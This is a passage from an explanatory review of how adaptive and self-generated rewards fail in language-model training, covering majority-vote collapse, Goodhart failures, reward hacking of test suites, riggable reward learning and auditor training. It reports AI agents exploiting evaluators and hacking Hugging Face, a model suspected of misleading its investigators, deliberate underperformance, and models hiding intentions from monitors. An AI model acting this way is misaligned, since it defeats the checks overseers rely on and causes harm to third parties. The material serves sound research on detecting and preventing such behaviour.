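All of these rewards make outputs the policy already favours more likely, an effect known as *sharpening*. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that for majority voting with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy after one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress, that answer's probability tends to 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves a similar result, with the corollary that the probability of a wrong majority answer also tends to 1.

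He and colleagues checked this on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step. On each problem, the same answer stayed the most common throughout, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% of the samples at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps.

Suppose a policy practises on ten problems. It answers seven of them correctly 60% of the time and the other three correctly 40% of the time, and on those three it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. With β = 1, and each round reaching its ideal policy, the results are:

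| Round | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy on the seven | Accuracy on the three | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy stops at 70% because nothing in the procedure adds information about which three majorities are wrong. The developer could have reached 70% without training by sampling many answers from the original policy and taking the most common one. After training, one sample is enough.

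He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for high-probability text. Its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model just became more confident.

### Early gains

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six language models using only the entropy reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 much harder problems of AIME 2024. They found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, where the model states its answer.

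Some of this improvement is better formatting. A model can lose marks for not putting its answer in the required box, so the researchers also trained with a reward for correct format alone. That raised the same model to 77.4% and 15.6%. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 50.2% before this training, 52.8% with either the format reward or random rewards, and 57.7% with the entropy reward. Majority voting and self-certainty reached 55.9% and 55.5%.

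Except on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with separate training questions, the models trained on the same problems they were tested on. The reward never uses the answers, so this isn't cheating, but the results are weak evidence of how the models would do on new problems. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward for only three of the six models, and by more than one point only for Mistral-7B, which started at 38%. The other five started between 75% and 96%, so they had less room to improve.

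### The rise and the fall

He and colleagues trained for longer and on more problems. Their main experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 17,000 maths problems and five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, two kinds of entropy reward and the probability of the whole response. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the true answers, but later accuracy on separate benchmarks fell while agreement kept rising.

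The rewards failed in different ways. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it favours short responses. At 0.9 per token, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of a hundred tokens has 0.00003. The policy trained on this reward learned to write very little. The entropy rewards are higher when the average entropy per token is lower, so padding raises them. If 50 tokens average 0.5 nats and the policy adds 50 repeated tokens that it predicts with certainty, the average falls to 0.25. Policies trained on these rewards became repetitive. Majority voting and self-certainty took the longest to fail.

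*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after confidence rewards caused collapse on maths, the repetition carried over to coding and general knowledge. But after majority-vote rewards caused collapse, scores on those tasks hardly changed, perhaps because the policy had corrupted only the final boxed answer.

The usual stabilisers did little to prevent collapse under majority voting. A KL penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps. Sampling more answers per problem should make each majority vote more reliable, but it made collapse happen sooner. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight. Averaging out noise therefore doesn't help here, because a more reliable vote identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, and the policy converges on that answer sooner. Even with all the most stable settings combined,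 the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The starting model clearly has a large effect on collapse. In experiments by He et al., DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate for the whole run, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed by step 40. He et al. conclude that the settings affect when collapse happens rather than whether it does. That is slightly too strong for their results, since a good enough starting model may last longer than most developers want to train.

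### When problems share parameters

A real policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so it can exceed the 70% ceiling in the ten-problem example, which treats each problem separately. In experiments reported by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored at most 50.8% on AIME 2024 when it took a majority vote over up to 1,024 of its own answers. After majority-vote training on the same 30 problems, its single answers averaged 68.1%.

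Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong vote does little harm unless other wrong votes push in the same direction, because each update adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The sum of 77 errors is about nine times as large as a single error (the square root of 77) if they push in unrelated directions, but 77 times as large if they all push the same way.

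In five models, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as random noise, while the updates from correct labels shared a direction. Averaged over enough problems, the majority-vote update pointed the same way as the update from true answers, within measurement error. In one batch, the update improved expected accuracy on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority was wrong. So training can use what the policy knows about some problems to correct its answers to others, without outside information.

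The errors have to be unrelated, though. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of the true labels at random, the update kept its direction, but it didn't when they flipped the same fraction by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. They also describe the match as local. It held at each checkpoint they examined, but the model trained on true answers still performed better in the end.

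### One answer to every problem

Sharpening explains why a policy becomes certain of its wrong answers, but not why some policies eventually give the same answer to every problem. If a policy only moved towards its majority answer on each problem, it would still give different answers to problems with different majority answers. Sharpening also doesn't explain why He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more training problems but not with 128 or fewer.

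Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces both to shared parameters. In his model there are N yes-or-no problems, and the policy's log-odds of answering "yes" to problem i are

u_i + λv.

Here u_i is specific to problem i, v is a general leaning towards "yes" that affects every problem, and λ is the strength of that leaning. With three votes per problem, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the current probability of "yes".

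Suppose half the problems have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4. Their updates are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in v. If a random change then raises v, so that the probabilities become about 0.65 and 0.45, the updates become +0.068 and −0.025, and v rises further. If the probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the change might move them to 0.92 and 0.12, where the updates are +0.062 and −0.080, and v falls back. A small change in v grows when the starting probabilities are between 0.21 and 0.79, and fades when they are outside that range.

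The outcome depends on a race. Each u_i gets only 1/N of the updates, so with more problems each one takes longer to leave the undecided range. The shared leaning gets a contribution from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. The critical number of problems is roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial random nudge and G is larger when the policy starts out less confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial preferences of 62%, the critical number was 536. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, agreement reached nearly 100% and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Policies that started beyond the dividing line never collapsed.

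Ding then modified a small neural network that had to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The modified network processed the digits in both orders and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled any general bias towards one answer. It never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a general bias back at the two higher strengths he tried, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs.

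This is good evidence that the shared leaning caused the collapse in that network. It is less general as a remedy, because the designer had to build in evidence about the goal before training, in this case the fact that swapping the two halves always reverses the correct answer.

A second intervention gave the policy a bonus for a balanced mix of answers across each batch, which required knowing only that both answers should be about equally common. Seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer without the bonus, compared with none of 24 when the bonus was large enough. Accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned some other rule that affected many problems at once, kept the answers balanced and was unrelated to the sums. The relocation argument fits this result well, because blocking one shared error let the next strongest replace it.

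The theory has not yet passed a test on a pretrained language model. Even in the small network, measurements made before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse. One network that should have been stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

In majority voting, each sampled answer counts as a vote on which answer is correct, so the policy helps determine which answers are rewarded. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of training on science problems. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula but again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's samples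 agreed.

Training raised agreement without raising correctness, so this is metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. It also meets Garrabrant's test for causal failure, because agreement among an untrained policy's samples is a reasonable guide to where correct answers are, but stops being one when training produces the agreement.

The failure can occur without an adversary, because nothing in the process has to anticipate the next reward or benefit from changing it. Each step favours answers that match the current majority, and the majority shifts as a side effect. The loss on the three problems in the earlier example is more ordinary, since the votes were wrong from the start and training committed the policy to them.

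If the developer recorded each problem's majority answer once, before training, the policy could not change the answers it is graded against. A policy that answered 0 to everything would then match very few of them. The original errors would remain, but the fixed objective would avoid this particular failure, so adapting an objective without evidence can be worse than not adapting it. Refinements of majority voting don't remove the difficulty. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method called TTRL-Guard, which is intended to intervene before a wrong majority becomes established, but notes that its reward still depends on the model's own answers.

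He et al. propose rewards that come from outside the policy's preferences. One source is existing text, which can be used, for instance, to reward a model for predicting the next passage. Another is any task where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as writing a program that passes given tests or a proof that software can verify.

They tried this with a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach 24, and the same model then checks the result. Accuracy rose well above what a confidence reward achieved. Around step 200 the policy began to exploit the checker and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy recovered while true performance kept rising. The check adds evidence about the goal, because whether an expression equals 24 doesn't depend on the policy's confidence. But that evidence is only as good as the model's checking, and the untuned version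 of the model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

### How much of the gain can be kept

Defenders of these rewards can accept all of this and still use them on small sets of problems for limited periods. In the comparison of dataset sizes, every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the policy saw each problem 600 times in a set of 32 and about once in a set of 16,384. On the small set, the samples soon agreed on every problem, which left nothing to learn from, so training more or less stopped by itself. Ding's race would predict this, since the problems settle before the shared leaning can grow, but He et al. suggest instead that small sets change the policy only locally. They found that training on 512 problems moved the policy about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32 did.

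A harsher test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model confidently wrong on all of them, yet its scores on separate benchmarks still improved. Better formatting may explain part of the improvement, since a format reward alone can raise scores substantially.

These rewards are most naturally used at test time, when a developer has a fixed set of unlabelled problems and wants the best answers to them. Training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a second competition, and accuracy then levelled off without collapsing. A developer with a large and varied training set isn't protected from collapse in this way and has to rely on early stopping.

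Early stopping is hard to time because agreement keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. Counting how often each final answer appears would expose a policy that answers 0 to every problem, but Ding's balanced networks would have passed that check. Measuring accuracy on a small set of labelled problems is more reliable. With 200 problems and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall of ten points or more. Training on true answers would need far more labels, and if these labels never enter the reward, the policy can't change them.

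## Adversarial Goodhart: when the policy can exploit the update rule

Keeping a few labels out of the reward protects them from a policy that merely drifts towards whatever earns the most, but may not protect them from one that can tell which answers the developer is likely to check. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the second case adversarial Goodhart, because the policy acts like an agent with its own aims. Under an adaptive objective, such a policy could exploit both the current scorer and the rule that will produce the next one.

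### When a policy counts as an adversary

During training, a policy can come to exploit a flaw in the scorer without having learned anything about the scorer. A sampled answer happens to trigger the flaw, earns a high reward and becomes more probable. Padding and the habit of opening replies with "Okay" could both spread this way. But a policy may also learn to distinguish what the scorer accepts from what the task requires, and then use the difference to look for flaws.

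These cases look alike until the developer repairs a flaw. Suppose each training step samples 512 answers, and any particular flaw turns up by chance in one answer in 10,000. Blind search takes about 20 steps on average to find a flaw, and about 20 more to find the next one after a repair. But if the policy has learned to look for flaws, and a new one turns up in one answer in 50, the next flaw will appear about ten times in the first step after a repair. An update rule that fixes flaws one at a time might fix them as fast as blind search finds them, but probably not as fast as a policy that looks for them.

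Researchers can draw this distinction by measuring what the policy has learned and how it responds to a repair, without having to decide whether it has intentions.

### Measuring what a policy knows about its scorer

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang trained seven language models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward. These tests had three known weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, not used in training, provided the gold score. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests.

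At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solves the problem, whether the evaluator would accept it, and, if those answers differ, why. The model did not see the test results. Two other language models graded its replies from 0 to 5. The *internalisation score* is the share of hacks for which all three replies earned at least 4.

The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The model had begun to answer the questions well long before that fall was complete. It could judge correctness by about step 27, predict the evaluator's verdict by step 47 and explain the gap by step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 0.25 in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164.

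The score also helped to predict later hacking. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high internalisation score averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, while those with a hack rate of 15% to 30% but a low score averaged only 25%. A developer who looked only at current hack rates would have expected the second group to hack more.

A model that knows about a gap may not exploit it. A careful code reviewer would also answer all three questions well, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities can serve honest work. Their best evidence that these abilities contribute to hacking is that suppressing the associated patterns in the model's internal activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.59. However, the intervention also increased ordinary failures, so they don't present it as a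 clean remedy.

### What happened when the reward changed

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied a 14-billion-parameter model and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate | Internalisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy tests | Approached 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Proxy tests with two of the three weaknesses closed | 0.49 to 0.61 through the remaining weakness after 60 steps | Not compared here |
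| Gold tests | 0.06 after 20 steps, later 0.03 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random reward | 0.04 to 0.07 | Fell to about 0.15 |
| Gold tests for 80 steps, then the original proxy tests | Rose from 0.03 to 0.25 in 22 steps | About 0.73 before the return |

Closing two weaknesses left nearly as much hacking as leaving all three open, because the policy moved to whichever weakness still earned reward. That result supports the relocation argument, but it doesn't require the policy to understand much. If the policy was already using all three weaknesses by step 180, ordinary selection would increase its use of the one that still earned reward. The policy's explanations of the remaining weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that weakness more, which is more suggestive of understanding.

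The rapid return of hacking also has more than one possible explanation. Hacking took 164 steps to become sustained from the initial model, but only 22 after the period of gold reward. Beigi and colleagues connect this speed to the internalisation score, which the gold reward had hardly changed. But the gold reward had also left 3% of programs as hacks, or about 15 in a batch of 512, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. Hacking could therefore have returned faster than it first arose even if the policy had learned nothing about the scorer.

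Returning a copy trained on random reward to the original proxy could separate these explanations, though none of the branches tried this. Random reward made hacks almost as rare as gold reward did, but it also lowered the internalisation score. If hacking returned slowly in that copy, knowledge of the scorer would be the likelier cause of the fast rebound. The reward changes were also tested on only one model, with weaknesses the researchers already knew about, so the exact speeds may not apply to other cases.

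Under either explanation, developers have another reason to keep old penalties active after a behaviour disappears. Accurate evidence about the goal suppressed hacking within 20 steps, so adaptation worked, but the effect depended on the reward staying accurate.

### Agents that investigated their evaluator

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident outside a controlled experiment, which came to light in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, conducted the investigation.

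According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible. The agents found ways to cheat and tried to get an automated evaluator to accept the results. They also divided the work of learning how to exploit the evaluation system, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that work.

The agents put effort into finding out how the scorer worked rather than just stumbling on a flaw, as one would expect of an adversary in the sense used here. But they were taking tests, so the episode is evidence of an attack on a scorer and doesn't show that they tried to shape their own later training.

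### Rigging the next reward

An attack on the adaptation itself would change which reward the update rule produces next. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this possibility for an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. Their *reward-learning process*, ρ, takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each possible reward function R. Under a policy π, the expected reward function is

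Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

The process is *unriggable* if this expectation is the same for every policy, from every point in the history. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can then reveal the reward function but can't change it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

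Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor function gives a reward of 1.

| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother always says banker and the father always says doctor | Asking the mother gives 10 and asking the father gives 1 | Riggable |
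| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | The odds are even either way, but the parents may disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| One coin toss decides the answer that both parents give | Either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |

In the riggable case, suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Both then rate asking her as worse than asking the father. The child still asks her, because being judged by the easier standard yields 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 available from asking the father.

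Unriggable processes can fail too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that makes it earn 1 if its opponent wins instead. The agent is still rewarded for a white win half the time and for a black win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it now earns its reward by losing, which is far easier than winning.

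An agent can also benefit by avoiding learning. In a small simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither was scored on the average of the banker and doctor reward functions. The agent collected the banker's money without asking, for a nominal score of 4.9. Under the doctor reward function alone, it scored −0.1, whereas going straight to the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9. The equivalent in training would be a policy that avoids any answer likely to prompt a correction.

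By these definitions, ordinary retraining of a reward model on the policy's answers is often riggable, even with accurate labels. In the earlier padding example, refitting cut the weight on length only if the policy varied its padding between answers. A policy that gained from later rewards would therefore benefit from keeping its padding uniform, because further padding would then earn three times as much as it would if the weight had been cut.

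Armstrong and colleagues propose a *counterfactual* remedy, in which the agent's reward is the one that the process would have learned if some default policy had acted instead. For example, the developer could define the reward as whatever an envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so doesn't change what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

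A developer could approximate the counterfactual remedy for rigging, which needs labels that the policy can't affect, by collecting every new label on answers from a frozen policy. But this gives up the main advantage of re-anchoring, because the remedy for extremal error needs labels on the current policy's answers.

A compromise would be to train two policies from the same starting point and use labels on each one's answers to build the other's reward. The answers would probably stay similar enough for the labels to be useful, and neither policy would affect its own reward directly. This could fail if the policies learned to help each other, or if both happened to change in ways that made the labels less useful. Armstrong and colleagues are not optimistic about a perfect solution, because they expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

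### When training gives credit for changing later conditions

A policy may have no tendency to exploit a riggable process, even though it has the opportunity. The agents that Armstrong and colleagues describe know how the learning process works and maximise the reward they will eventually have. Ordinary training, by contrast, does not credit a policy's actions for rewards that come after later updates.

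Krueger and colleagues test how reliable that protection is using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward at the current step by 0.5 and raises it at the next step by 1. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. But an agent trained only for immediate reward should always defect, since defecting gives a higher immediate reward at every step.

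A simple policy-gradient method learned to defect. When Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that copied the best of several learners, cooperation became common, especially in large populations. This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, before a learner could receive the delayed payoff from its current move. The likely reason is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier move.

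Q-learning failed in a similar way without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time even though it was set to optimize only immediate reward. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it tended to have cooperated on the previous step too, and it therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

The same kind of correlation could affect a developer who compares adaptive runs. Suppose ten runs produce equally good policies, but each has its own retrained reward model, and the models' leniency has a standard deviation of 1 point. The run with the highest reward will have a reward model about 1.5 points more lenient than average. If the developer builds on that run and repeats the process, leniency accumulates even though no policy planned it. Scoring all ten policies with the same gold scorer would remove this source of selection.

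A small test in which a weak policy doesn't exploit its update rule is little evidence that a strong policy won't. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, an outer loop that copied successful learners increased the shift in users' interests only once prediction accuracy passed 60%. Below that, the outer loop was associated with less shift than ordinary training.

A capable policy might also have reasons to affect training that come from before the current run. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) shows that developers can train models to underperform in ways that resist later reinforcement learning. A curriculum based on success rates would treat this underperformance as a lack of ability and might stop offering those tasks. Giving no credit across updates wouldn't prevent this, because the policy would already have the tendency when training began.

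### Training an auditor against an attacker

Adaptation can also help the developer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an auditor to recognise exploitative answers while another policy was trained to produce ones the auditor would miss. They then trained a new policy with a reward that fell when the auditor rated an answer as likely to be exploitative. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the tests without a general solution.

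| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | Reward with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding problems solved on the first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor prevented about 73% of the rise in code gaming and 93% of the rise in sycophancy, with no loss of coding performance. The pattern was similar for two other models. If adaptation only replaced old exploits with new ones, we would expect the new policy to find as many that the auditor missed, but on these measures it didn't.

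The auditor may outperform a retrained reward model because it uses the reward model's internal representations. On a set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploitative ones 0.89, while the auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The researchers instead attribute the advantage to the auditor checking answers throughout training, whereas retraining is a one-time fix. That explanation seems weaker because the auditor is frozen while the final policy trains, so the policy is optimized against a fixed reward in both cases.

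Freezing the auditor also prevents the final policy from influencing it, because all the adaptation takes place before the final run, against a policy that the developer can discard. The comparison doesn't measure this advantage. However, the auditor learns only from weaknesses that the attacker finds. In a test of transfer between tasks, an auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

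### Secrecy, random checks and speed

Garrabrant's suggestion of keeping the proxy secret might help against a weak adversary, but each reward reveals information about the scorer. In principle, ten well-chosen yes-or-no verdicts are enough to single out one of 1,024 possible rules. In the programming experiments, the models never saw the tests or the list of weaknesses but still learned to exploit those weaknesses. Secrecy is therefore more useful for checks that never affect the reward, such as a private set of gold tests that the developer consults occasionally.

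Random checks can discourage exploits even if the policy knows how the checks work. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns a reward of 1 about 30% of the time, while an exploit always earns 1 unless the developer runs a more accurate test. If the developer checks a random fraction q of the answers and gives caught exploits 0, an exploit earns 1 − q on average. Honest work then has a higher average reward only if q is above 0.7. If a caught exploit earns −6 instead, its average reward is 1 − 7q, and q only needs to be above 0.1.

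The large penalty makes occasional checks effective, but it also makes their accuracy more important. If the check mistakes 5% of correct answers for exploits, each correct answer loses 0.035 on average at q = 0.1, which is tolerable. Exploits that the check never catches keep their full reward. The policy also must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. If the developer checks mainly short programs, for instance, the policy may learn to solve the problems that need short programs and exploit the tests on those that need long ones.

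Faster updates give an exploit less time to spread. In the programming experiment, the hack rate rose from 3% to 25% in the 22 steps after the original proxy returned. If the odds of a hack grew by the same factor at each step, the hack rate would have been about 5% after five steps and 8% after ten. A rule that found and penalised the exploit by step five could have stopped it while it was still rare.

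Rare exploits are harder to notice, though. Dynalize used samples of 32 answers and needed at least two examples of a hack. At a hack rate of 5%, a sample of that size contains two or more slightly less than half the time, so Dynalize would often have to wait for another cycle. Reviewing 200 answers would provide about ten examples, but would take more work. Speed can also make things worse where training selects among learners. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, shorter intervals between rounds of selection made the unwanted behaviour more common.

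### Repairs that come too late

A penalty written in response to an exploit, as in Dynalize, can't act before the exploit appears. Wang and colleagues compare this problem to unknown vulnerabilities in computer security and warn that a filter tuned to past exploits may miss new ones. They recommend training attackers to keep generating new exploits, much as the auditing experiment does.

The internalisation score gives some warning of hacking. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. A developer could have paused the run then and repaired the tests while most solutions were still legitimate. Beigi and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results, but they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

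The score is safer as an alarm that leads people to inspect the tests than as a term in the reward. If developers added it to the reward to discourage the model from learning about the evaluator's gaps, the model could instead learn to answer the questions badly. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, models trained against a monitor similarly learned to hide their intentions.

An alarm that leads to a repair is part of the update rule. Runs that trigger no alarm continue unchanged, so a developer who starts many runs and keeps only those selects for low alarm scores, whatever causes them. To limit this, the developer could use the alarm to decide when to inspect a run and gold tests to decide which runs to keep.

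Another option, described by Wang and colleagues, is to ask the model for a separate report after it finishes a task and reward the report's honesty independently of the task result. Admitting to an exploit then doesn't lower the policy's task reward. This reduces the policy's incentive to hide the exploit, but the developer still needs accurate evidence to check whether the reports are true.

### Errors that the evaluator shares

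The update rule can also stop making useful corrections because the evaluator and the policy share an error. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers contain a fault, the faults come in 100 equally common kinds, and the evaluator detects 90 of them. Training then removes those 90 kinds, after which the evaluator finds no faults. The actual fault rate falls to 2% if sound answers replace the removed ones, but stays at 20% if answers with the ten undetected kinds of fault replace them.

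The relocation argument predicts the second outcome. The programming experiment came close to it. With two of three weaknesses closed, the policy exploited the third at a hack rate of 0.49 to 0.61. The auditing experiment came closer to the first outcome, at least for sycophancy. Which outcome occurs may depend on how easily the policy can find another exploit, and on whether the developer fixes a whole class of exploits or one example at a time.

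Repeated retraining can make a shared error harder to remove. If a judge approves a bad answer and the next judge learns from that approval, the new judge is trained to match the error. Wang and colleagues warn of this convergence on a shared error. They also describe work suggesting that a strong policy with a weak supervisor may do well on the qualities the supervisor can judge and neglect the rest.

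The investigation of the Hugging Face attack faced a version of this problem. According to Mother Jones, the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks, because there was not enough time for a manual analysis. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous". OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the week of the attack and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices, so they had less opportunity to check the analysis by hand.

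This kind of credulity can arise without collusion between models. A judge that rates the same explanations as convincing as the policy does will tend to accept the policy's excuses, and its labels will train the next reward model to accept them too. A judge from another developer may help, but only to the extent that its errors differ.
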